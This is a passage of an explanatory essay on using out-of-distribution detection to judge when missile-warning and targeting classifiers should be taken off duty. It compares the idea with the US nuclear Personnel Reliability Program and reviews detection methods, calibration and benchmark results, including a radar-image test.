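# Out-of-distribution detection as a fitness-for-duty check for missile-warning and targeting classifiers

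## Fitness checks for nuclear personnel and the idea of checking a classifier

Out-of-distribution detection is a group of methods for recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. These methods are needed because a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, normally assigns one of its categories even to inputs that belong in none of them. This is a problem for missile-warning classifiers, which sort sensor tracks into missile launches and other events, and for targeting classifiers, which assign detected objects to classes of military target or non-target.

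Under the US Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), commanders certify people for nuclear weapons duties, monitor them continuously, and take them off duty if they show signs of being unfit. Out-of-distribution detection might do a similar job for a classifier by signalling that the software is working outside the conditions it was built for, early enough for someone to stop relying on it. The strength of the comparison depends on what the personnel check involves, which is less like a test at the start of each day than the phrase "fitness for duty" suggests.

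### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

The current rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), a manual that combines the Defense Department's general procedure with the Air Force's additions. They apply to people who handle nuclear weapons, the material inside them, and the systems that command them. Missile crews and bomber pilots hold "critical" positions, while a driver who moves weapons but has no technical knowledge of them holds a "controlled" one.

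The certifying official, normally the unit's commander, decides who is fit. Before certifying a candidate, the official confirms a security investigation (to Top Secret level for critical positions, Secret for controlled ones), reads the personnel file, and interviews the candidate in person. A physician known as the competent medical authority, or staff trained for the purpose, screens the health records. The candidate takes a drug test within thirty duty days before or after certification. The qualifying criteria include mental alertness, technical proficiency, and flexibility in adjusting to changes in the working environment, including emergencies. Of these qualities, a classifier is least likely to have flexibility.

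Continuing evaluation follows certification and relies mostly on people's reports. Certified individuals must report anything that could affect their own reliability, and anything similar they notice in a certified colleague. Supervisors report on subordinates, medical staff report conditions and treatments, and Air Force investigators report what they find. These reports must reach the certifying official, often through an administrator called the unit PRP monitor, before the person concerned next performs nuclear duties. For example, if a doctor prescribes a sedating drug that could impair someone's judgement, the official must be told immediately.

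None of the scheduled checks on certified people is daily. Military members take a drug test once every calendar year, and everyone submits an updated security questionnaire every five years. Monitors review the roster at least monthly, and refresher training is due within fifteen months. Observation and the duty to report apply from day to day, but the manual sets no interval for them. It requires certifying officials to observe their people "on a frequent and consistent basis." When someone has gone unobserved for more than sixty days, on deployment or leave, the unit screens the records from that period and the certifying official interviews the person again before they return to duty.

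A person can be removed from nuclear duties by suspension or by decertification. Suspension takes effect at once and does not start any action to revoke the certification. Many people may recommend it, but only the certifying official may order it. It lasts up to three months, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. If the cause disappears, or the official finds that its effects are under control, the person goes back to work. If the cause persists, the official must complete decertification before the year is out. The official gives written reasons within fifteen working days, and a more senior reviewing official then examines the case. A decertified person can seek reinstatement once the original reason no longer exists, but the head of the military department or a delegated headquarters office must approve it, and the person must repeat the whole initial screening.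 Someone removed for an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of strict aftercare.

A person can lose nuclear duties under this system without having made a mistake at work. Debt, a new prescription or a bereavement may be enough, because the grounds for suspension are conditions that make failure more likely. The Department of the Air Force treats removal as neither punishment nor grounds for discipline, and asks certifying officials for an "overall common sense judgment" of the whole person. The program is an attractive model for software because a detector of unfamiliar inputs also reports a condition rather than an error.

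### Three warning roles, and where a classifier would sit

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, divided missile warning into three roles in a 2011 instruction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the definitions from a redacted copy ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation). A newer version may have since replaced the instruction, but the three roles describe steps that any warning system has to carry out.

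Detection means identifying a missile launch or nuclear explosion against background noise, such as aurora, solar glare and interference, and against the known population of satellites. In the next step, discrimination, operators and computers analyse the event's direction, location and other characteristics to decide whether it threatens US interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres. The information then moves upwards quickly. According to Space Operations Command (2022), space warning units supply the missile warning centres and the command centre of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command. Those centres send processed warnings and threat assessments to the president and the Canadian prime minister, among others.

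Each role has some rate of "anomalous reports", which Strategic Command treated as adjustable but impossible to reduce to zero. Hayes shows this adjustment in two related missions, which use the same infrared satellites. Warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous, because a false report could influence a nuclear decision. For warning of short-range missiles in a regional war, speed is the priority, and commanders accept more false reports to get it.

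A classifier that separates real missile tracks from false ones belongs in the detection role, although its task could also be called discrimination. Detection comes first in the chain, so people in later roles have a chance to catch a false track that the classifier wrongly passes, but they have nothing to work on if it wrongly removes a real one.

### A warning classifier: False Track Reduction

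The best-documented public example is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that detect the heat of missile launches. The idea won an internal Space Force competition. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, put the budget at $5.4 million and described software that assesses dozens of features of a track in real time, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and judges whether the event is real or false. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 tracks, it cut false missile tracks by 80% without discarding any real event.

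That is a good result for the kinds of event in those tracks, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a kind of missile missing from them. John Stengel, who directs the Northrop Grumman business that developed the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that when countries modify their weapons or produce new ones, his company has to add those to the training scenarios "so that the system knows about it." From a new weapon's first flight until the company retrains the software, the classifier has not been trained on any example of that weapon.

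Accounts differ on what happens to a doubtful track in the meantime. Kane, in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, compared the software to a spam filter and said its purpose was to reduce the false events presented to operators. Stengel said the software marks a track as probably not a missile but still presents it to the operator. A filter that hides tracks can hide a real missile, whereas a label leaves it on the screen but may lead the operator to dismiss it. Both accounts cannot be true of every track, since showing operators everything would not reduce what they have to look at. Perhaps the software hides the clear cases and presents the doubtful ones, in which case a great deal depends on how well it can tell which cases are doubtful.

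It is not publicly known whether the software is in use. Sodders gave early 2025 as the target for operational acceptance, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported a schedule that put it into the SBIRS ground stations that year. On 23 September 2025, Space Operations Command announced that the squadron that runs infrared missile warning from Colorado had accepted new data-processing software. But that software was part of a different programme, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), and came from a different company, SciTec (2025), which advertises AI and machine learning "throughout the stack." Neither SciTec's announcement nor the one from Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, mentions False Track Reduction. Northrop's algorithms may have entered the older ground stations on schedule, been added to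 FORGE, or never been deployed. SciTec's statement supports the broader point that machine learning of some kind now runs inside American missile warning.

The Pentagon wants to use more AI in missile warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military, invited companies to propose software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) links the request to the shortage of interceptors and the load on human operators in recent wars. Under DIU's request, titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software must display data within five seconds of receiving it, with a goal of two seconds. Alerts must carry confidence scores, and they may go to an analyst,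 to a human supervisor of an automated process, or straight into automated workflows.

A confidence score usually measures how far the software's top answer outscores the others, so it does not necessarily drop when an input resembles nothing in the training data. DIU complains that threat models are hard to keep current with existing tools, and it lists monitoring and retraining among the features that would set a proposal apart. Its required attributes do not include a separate signal that an input is unfamiliar.

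### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same source and conditions as the classifier's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when either differs. For example, if a warning classifier was trained on several years of SBIRS tracks, a new launch is in-distribution when the missile appears often in those tracks and the same satellite observes it in similar weather.

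The inputs a classifier receives in use can differ from its training data in two ways. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. For example, a targeting classifier might be trained on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a radar that builds an image from a moving platform, that all show tanks from a shallow angle. From a steep angle, the same tank produces a different pattern of reflections. Missile warning is going through a change of this kind now. Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program ahead of a new architecture. FORGE will take in data from sensors in low, medium and polar orbits as well as high ones, so a known type of missile will leave tracks that look different from those in older training data.

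Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training. For example, a classifier trained only on images of tanks and trucks will label a rocket launcher as one or the other. A new missile type is also a semantic shift for software that names missile types. For software that answers only "real" or "false", it is strictly a covariate shift, because the new missile still belongs under "real". Whether a shift is semantic or covariate therefore depends partly on how finely the designers divided the labels, but the new missile is out-of-distribution in both cases.

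Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. Near novelties closely resemble it. Examples are a tank variant with a different turret and a new missile whose exhaust and early climb match those of an older one. Far novelties are clearly different from the training data, such as a track with an impossible speed caused by a sensor fault, or a fishing boat shown to a classifier for armoured vehicles. The distinction matters because an adversary's next missile is more likely to be a near novelty than a far one.

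A novelty detector gives each input x a familiarity score s(x) and raises a flag when the score falls below a threshold t. A false novelty flag is a flag on an in-distribution input, such as a routine launch. A missed novelty is an out-of-distribution input that the detector accepts as familiar, such as a new missile that resembles an old one. Raising t produces more false novelty flags and fewer missed novelties.

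Researchers commonly summarise a detector's performance with two numbers. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. An FPR95 of 40% would mean that the detector misses four in ten unfamiliar tracks while wrongly flagging one in twenty familiar ones.

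When an input is flagged, the classifier may abstain, withholding its answer and passing the case to a person. For example, an operator would receive an unfamiliar track without a verdict of "false", and an image analyst would receive a picture of an odd vehicle without the label "tank".

### The proposal

Under the proposal, a novelty detector runs beside the classifier and scores every input against a threshold that its operators set in advance. When an input scores below the threshold, the detector flags it, the classifier abstains, and a person or another sensor handles the case. An officer also monitors the flags as they accumulate, and is authorized to withdraw the classifier's duty status (the judgement that people may rely on it for a period) when the flags show that conditions have moved away from those of its training. The classifier returns to duty after retraining and a new test.

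The proposal is attractive partly because military officials already acknowledge the gap it is meant to fill. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, who warned that if the data going into an AI system is corrupt, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound. Neuman's remedy was to keep a human in the loop. That helps only if the track reaches the human and something, such as a novelty flag, prompts them to doubt the output.

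Missile warning also has a precedent for taking equipment off duty. Under the 2011 instruction, as Hayes recounts, crews of the regional warning system could shut off their own reporting links when a system fault was producing false reports, until someone corrected it. That rule applied to known faults, whereas the proposal would have crews act on unfamiliar inputs before anyone knows of an error.

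The analogy with personnel is looser than it first appears, however. A certifying official judges a worker over a period, using many people's observations, and the judgement covers whatever work the person does next. A detector judges only one input, so its flag on one track implies nothing about the next, which may be routine. A missile officer on sedatives has also changed since certification while the job has stayed the same, whereas a classifier facing a new missile is the same program that passed its tests, and the world has changed around it. In the personnel program's terms, a detector's flags are at most equivalent to a colleague's reports, and each covers only a single input. Someone still has to act as the certifying official, with a rule for turning reports about inputs into a decision about the classifier.

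The personnel program also has evidence of a kind the proposal still needs. When a doctor reports a sedating prescription, medical knowledge links the drug to impaired judgement. A low familiarity score has no such backing until somebody shows what the score measures and that the classifier tends to get low-scoring inputs wrong.

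## How a detector scores an unfamiliar input

Most novelty detectors use numbers that a classifier has already computed while classifying the input. The classifier, normally a neural network, first converts the input x (such as the pixels of a radar image or the speed and brightness of a track) into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called features, h(x). Training adjusts the network until inputs of the same class have similar features. The network's last layer combines the features into a class score z_c for each class c, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. The detector computes the familiarity score s(x) from the features, the class scores or both, and compares it with the threshold t.

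These detectors are "post-hoc", meaning engineers attach them to a finished classifier without retraining it. That would suit a warning classifier that has already passed its acceptance tests. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on how to choose among detectors, divides them into two main families, one based on the classifier's output and the other on the geometry of its features.

### Scores from the classifier's output

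The softmax function turns class scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_c(x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest class probability as a familiarity score, s(x) = max_c p_c(x). The idea is that training teaches the network to give one class a much higher probability than the others on familiar inputs, while the gap tends to be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

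The score is useful for comparing inputs but misleading as a probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The detector still had an AUROC of 90% on this test because real digits usually scored even higher. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) widened the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by dividing the class scores by a large constant before the softmax step and slightly altering each input to raise its score. In one test, this cut the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

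Softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. Adding 10 to all of them changes nothing, so the method throws away their overall level. The energy score keeps it:

s(x) = −E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The largest class score dominates this sum, so the result is close to that score, which training pushes up for familiar inputs. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) compared softmax and energy scores on two real images, one familiar and one not. The familiar image had a top softmax probability of 1.0 and the unfamiliar one 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%.

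### Scores from the features

The second family measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. They averaged the features of each class to get a centre μ_c, and computed one covariance matrix V, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest centre:

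s(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix V⁻¹ rescales the distance so that a deviation of two units counts for more in a feature that hardly varies among tanks than in one that varies widely. In one test, this score had an FPR95 of about 9%, compared with 54% for the method of Liang and colleagues.

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud around its centre. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of real networks and found that they did not have this shape. Their method does not assume it. It scales every feature list to length one, measures the distance from the new input to every training example, and sorts the distances. The score is s(x) = −r_k(x), where r_k(x) is the k-th smallest distance. They used k = 50 for a training set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes.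 A k well above one gives some protection against stray or mislabelled training examples, since a single close neighbour cannot make an input look familiar. With the same classifier, their method had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis distance.

### A worked example

Suppose a targeting classifier has three classes (tank, truck and gun) and two features, a and b. Its class scores are a for tank, b for truck and −(a + b) for gun. In the training data, the tanks are centred at (4, 0), the trucks at (0, 4) and the guns at (−4, −4). Within each class, the two features vary independently with a variance of 1, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary distance.

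Suppose a familiar tank has features (3, 1), and a rocket launcher, which belongs to no class in the training data, has features (9, 3). The launcher's features have the same pattern as the tank's but are three times as strong.

| | Tank (familiar) | Rocket launcher (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores: tank, truck, gun | 3, 1, −4 | 9, 3, −12 |
| Top softmax probability | 88.0% | 99.8% |
| Negative energy | 3.1 | 9.0 |
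| Squared distance to nearest centre | 2 | 34 |

Softmax scores the launcher as more familiar than the tank because tripling the class scores also triples the gaps between them. Any softmax threshold that accepts the tank will therefore also accept the launcher, along with its wrong label, "tank". The distance score ranks the two in the opposite order. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of familiar inputs lie within a squared distance of 6 from their own centre, so a threshold of −6 accepts the tank and flags the launcher.

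The energy score fails here, like softmax, because the launcher's class scores are unusually high. The nearest-neighbour method also fails because it scales both feature lists to length one, which makes them identical and gives the two vehicles the same score. If the launcher's features had been (4, 0), exactly those of an average tank, no score computed from these features could have distinguished it from that tank. A detector can only use differences that the classifier's features preserve, and training preserves the ones that help separate the known classes.

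### Ensembles and density models

One way around a single network's blind spots is to train several. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on the same data from different random starting points, with five as the default number. If network m gives the class probabilities p_m(x) and the average over all M networks is p̄(x), their disagreement is

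D(x) = Σ_m KL(p_m(x) ‖ p̄(x))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The familiarity score is s(x) = −D(x). Training forces the networks to agree on familiar inputs, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere.

When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, averaging the outputs of more networks spread the probabilities more evenly across the digits. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so networks with the same training data can share the same mistake on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing, and engineers cannot add it to a classifier they have trained only once.

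A density model, seemingly the most direct approach, is a separate network that learns how probable each possible input is. Its score is s(x) = log p(x). But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that several such models, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are "simpler" than the training data.

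A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Typical sequences have about 60 heads, and each is less probable than 100 heads. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed this explanation for the house numbers. They suggested checking whether an input's probability is typical of the training data, so that an input can be flagged because its probability is too high. This check caught the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases, but not all. For missile warning, the danger would be a smooth, featureless track that a density model rates as more normal than any real launch.

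### Training on sample outliers

The methods so far use only familiar data. Outlier exposure adds a collection of inputs that belong to none of the classes, and trains the classifier to give them no clear answer. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, minimised this loss:

L = average over familiar (x, y) of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers x′ of [H(U; p(x′))]

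The first term is the usual classification loss, which is small when the classifier gives a high probability to the correct class y. In the second, H(U; p(x′)) = −(1/K) Σ_c log p_c(x′), where K is the number of classes and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. With three classes, H is 3.08 for an outlier with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 1.10, the lowest possible value, for one with a third for each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. After this training, the ordinary softmax score works much better as a detector.

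In tests by Liu and colleagues, outlier exposure cut the average FPR95 of the softmax score from 51% to 8.5%. Their own version, which trains the network to separate the energies of familiar inputs and outliers by a margin, reached 3.3%. The benefit also extended to kinds of outlier absent from training. For example, a classifier of house numbers that had seen ordinary photographs as outliers could then detect emojis as outliers too.

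The choice of training outliers matters, however. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier. Real, varied outliers worked, and photographs of this kind are free to download. A missile-warning classifier would need a similarly varied stock of strange infrared tracks. Developers could simulate some, but the classifier might learn the quirks of the simulator, much as the image classifier memorised the noise.

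### Setting the threshold

Whatever the score, the threshold t is usually chosen using only familiar data. Sun and colleagues chose the value that accepts a high share of that data, such as 95%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the same step for nearest-neighbour distances. The distances for n reference examples are sorted, and the threshold is the distance at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of familiar inputs that the user will tolerate being wrongly flagged as novel.

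It is safer to set the detector's threshold using familiar inputs that were not in the training set. Training fits the network to its examples, so they tend to score as more familiar than new inputs from the same source. A threshold based on training examples will usually flag more familiar inputs as novel than planned.

Conformal calibration turns this procedure into a guarantee. Suppose the operators of a warning classifier set aside 999 familiar tracks and score them. When a new track arrives, they count how many of the 999 scored as low or lower, add one, and divide by 1,000. In general, with n calibration scores s_1 to s_n, they compute

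q(x) = (1 + number of s_i ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flag the track if q(x) is at most α. If the new track is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. With α at 5%, it has to be among the lowest fifty to trigger a flag, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The argument requires the new track and the calibration tracks to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but tracks from a new satellite don't if the calibration tracks came from an old one. Covariate shift is enough to break the guarantee. After such a shift, the detector's false-flag rate could climb far above 5% even if the classifier still labeled every track correctly.

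Even when the condition holds, the 5% guarantee is only an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have collected and over all familiar tracks. With 999 calibration tracks, the true false-flag rate for the set they actually have will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. If submarine-launched missiles made up 3% of familiar tracks, the detector could flag every one and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating each class separately would fix this, but it requires enough examples of each. The guarantee also limits only false novelty flags, not missed novelties, so a score drawn at random would satisfy it.

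Operators also have to decide what to count as familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish the conditions in which a system is meant to operate from the part of them that its model has learned. Their example is a rare traffic sign that a self-driving car is supposed to handle but that its model may not have learned, because it appears in only a few training images. Flagging that sign would be useful, even though an engineer who looked only at the list of approved conditions would call it a false alarm.

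### Reading AUROC and FPR95

The two standard measures can diverge. For example, a detector might give four familiar inputs scores of 9, 8, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar inputs scores of 6 and 3. The familiar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, so the AUROC is 87.5%. But a threshold low enough to accept all four familiar inputs also accepts the unfamiliar input that scored 6, so the detector misses half of the unfamiliar inputs.

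AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no commander would choose. FPR95 describes a single threshold, so it is closer to what an operator would experience. However, a busy warning centre may want to accept 99% of familiar tracks, and it would then miss a larger share of novelties than the FPR95. Readers who compare papers should check the definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues use the name FPR95 for the reverse quantity, the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when a detector catches 95% of outliers. Lee and colleagues report the share of unfamiliar inputs caught, which is 100% minus the FPR95.

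### Which detectors lead now

Recent benchmarks disagree about the best detector. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of one network, all with the same design and trained on the same photographs by different methods. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network with their values on training data, came second and was more consistent. The maximum softmax score ranked low.

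No detector was best in every setting. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. SCALE and similar methods did best on networks with standard training but could be mediocre on others. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) also found that detectors which edit activations perform inconsistently, and traced this to differences in how activations are distributed between networks.

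Distance methods did better in a harder test. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that had been in the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, for years without belonging to any of those classes. These were near novelties that had already fooled people, such as a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". Variants of the Mahalanobis distance were best on six of the eight classifiers tested, usually by a small margin. But the lowest FPR95 for any of these classifiers was 64.4%, so even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. On older test sets, the best detector for one of the same classifiers had an FPR95 as low as 1.2%.

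The winning variants scale each feature vector to length one, as the nearest-neighbour method does, so they would have missed the rocket launcher in the worked example. On real photographs, using the vector's length evidently hurts detection more often than it helps. These benchmarks can't settle whether the same is true of radar images or infrared tracks.

Rozumnyi and colleagues had more success with models that match images to written names. When they gave these models about 20,000 names, generated by a language model, of things that resemble the known classes but fall outside them, the best FPR95 fell to about 51%. It fell to 6% when they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The models could therefore distinguish the images well if they had the right names. Intelligence analysts who could list the vehicles an adversary might field would have part of that advantage, but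 their list would omit any weapon they had not anticipated.

Results from photographs may also overstate how well the methods work. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Distance methods were again the strongest family, but the best detector had an average AUROC of only 53%, barely better than guessing. Missile tracks, like materials data, consist of physical measurements, so a detector's success on photographs is weak evidence that it would work on missile tracks.

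In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, detection improved with the network's accuracy up to the level that standard training achieves, then declined slightly as more advanced training raised accuracy further. Retraining can therefore make a classifier more accurate but its novelty detector worse, so both have to be tested before the classifier returns to duty.

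## Whether a novelty flag predicts a wrong answer

A fitness check is useful only if the classifier is wrong more often on the inputs the check flags than on the rest. Most benchmarks of novelty detectors test only whether a detector can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

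*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" if the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not the input is out-of-distribution. Two networks trained on the same data can get different inputs wrong, even though the same inputs are out-of-distribution for both.

Suppose a warning classifier correctly labels the track of a new type of missile "real". A novelty flag on that track would be accurate, but it would cause a right answer to be withheld. If the classifier instead labels a familiar type of missile "false", even a perfect novelty detector would let the error through. Novelty guarantees a wrong answer only when the input belongs to none of the known classes, because every answer the classifier can give is then wrong.

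Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which test images were unfamiliar. They tried it on two network designs and 27 sets of altered or unrelated images. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because those errors were on familiar images. Under covariate shift, it missed a larger share and rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the test photographs reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph would have discarded about four correct answers for each wrong one.

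Unfamiliar inputs are likely to be rarer in service than in these tests, so a novelty flag could miss a much larger share of the classifier's errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are unfamiliar, and the classifier gets all 10 wrong along with 5% of the other 990. It would then make about 60 errors, and a perfect novelty detector would catch 10 of them.

Missing the other 50 is tolerable in a fitness check, provided that flags reliably mark inputs on which the classifier does worse than usual. Acceptance tests on familiar tracks would already have shown the 5% error rate, and commanders would have approved the classifier knowing about it. The check is meant to reveal when the error rate has risen above that level.

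### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on a classifier are unreliable even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Softmax and similar scores measure how sure the classifier is about which known class fits. Distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures the chance that the input came from a different source. By Bayes' rule, that chance is

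P(new | x) = π p_new(x) / [π p_new(x) + (1 − π) p_train(x)]

where p_train(x) and p_new(x) are the probabilities of the input under the training source and the new source, and π is the share of inputs that come from the new source. Familiar data contain no information about p_new or π, so a detector trained only on familiar data depends on an assumption about what novelties look like.

Softmax scores flag an input as unfamiliar when the classifier is unsure of its answer, but classifiers can also be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. For example, a familiar kind of photograph may show several objects and so have several correct labels. Classifiers were unsure about such photographs, and softmax scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. When Li and colleagues tested a network trained only on cars and trucks on images of dogs,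 it labelled many of them "truck" with about the same confidence as it did real trucks.

Distance scores failed on dogs too. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had never required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

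These are small networks, but larger ones have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images. The softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and three other scores based on the classifier's output, including energy, all averaged above 60%.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much of the error any better score could remove. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, which an operator could not do before encountering the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network, pretrained on images from across the internet, this classifier's AUROC was more than five points below 100% on the hardest set. They call the shortfall irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it somewhat.

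Real detectors did worse than the linear classifier, largely because they used every feature when only some distinguished the unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten points on average, but which features were useful varied with the kind of novelty. Tuning a detector to catch one new launcher could therefore make it worse at catching a different one.

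This is a strong case against treating the scores as measures of novelty, but a fitness check has to measure error. If a score flags an ambiguous but familiar image, a benchmark counts the flag as a false positive, yet the classifier may well be wrong about that image. The scores could therefore be useful for detecting errors even if they detect novelty poorly, so they have to be tested against the classifier's actual mistakes.

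### A test on military radar images

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* describes such a test by researchers at a US Navy centre, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractor Dynetics. They used SAR images of ten classes of military target, which are available as both real measurements and carefully matched simulations. A classifier that could learn from simulations would be valuable because measured radar images are expensive to collect.

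The team trained 50 copies of a small network on simulated images taken from a shallow angle. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. Adding heavy random noise to the images during training raised accuracy from 11–26% to 73–92% on a set of real images that the team used to choose the noise level.

They used the nearest-neighbour method as the novelty detector and set its threshold to flag about 1% of noisy simulated images. They then tested plain simulated images, measured images from similar angles, and 114 measured images from a steeper angle of about 30 degrees. The steep-angle images covered only two of the ten classes. None of these sets contained a new class, so the networks could in principle have classified every image correctly.

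The team examined the flags in detail for four networks, chosen to span the range of accuracy on measured images, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest):

| Test images | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated | Flagged | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| | Accuracy on accepted images | 95.9% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| | Accuracy on flagged images | 82.7% | 69.2% | 80.0% | 74.4% |
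| Plain simulated | Flagged | 66.2% | 92.0% | 48.3% | 90.6% |
| | Accuracy on accepted images | 98.9% | 83.2% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| | Accuracy on flagged images | 98.2% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 93.2% |
| Measured, shallow angle | Flagged | 30.2% | 30.3% | 15.8% | 32.1% |
| | Accuracy on accepted images | 76.3% | 84.7% | 82.8% | 91.7% |
| | Accuracy on flagged images | 52.2% | 68.6% | 72.3% | 77.8% |
| Measured, steep angle | Flagged | 87.7% | 88.6% | 81.6% | 95.6% |
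| | Accuracy on accepted images | 35.7% | 61.5% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| | Accuracy on flagged images | 25.0% | 68.3% | 38.7% | 79.8% |

The flags were almost useless as warnings of error on plain simulated images. The detector flagged between 48% and 92% of these images, but the networks classified at least 91% of the flagged ones correctly. Network B was more accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones. The plain images did differ from the noisy ones used in training, but the difference made them no harder to classify.

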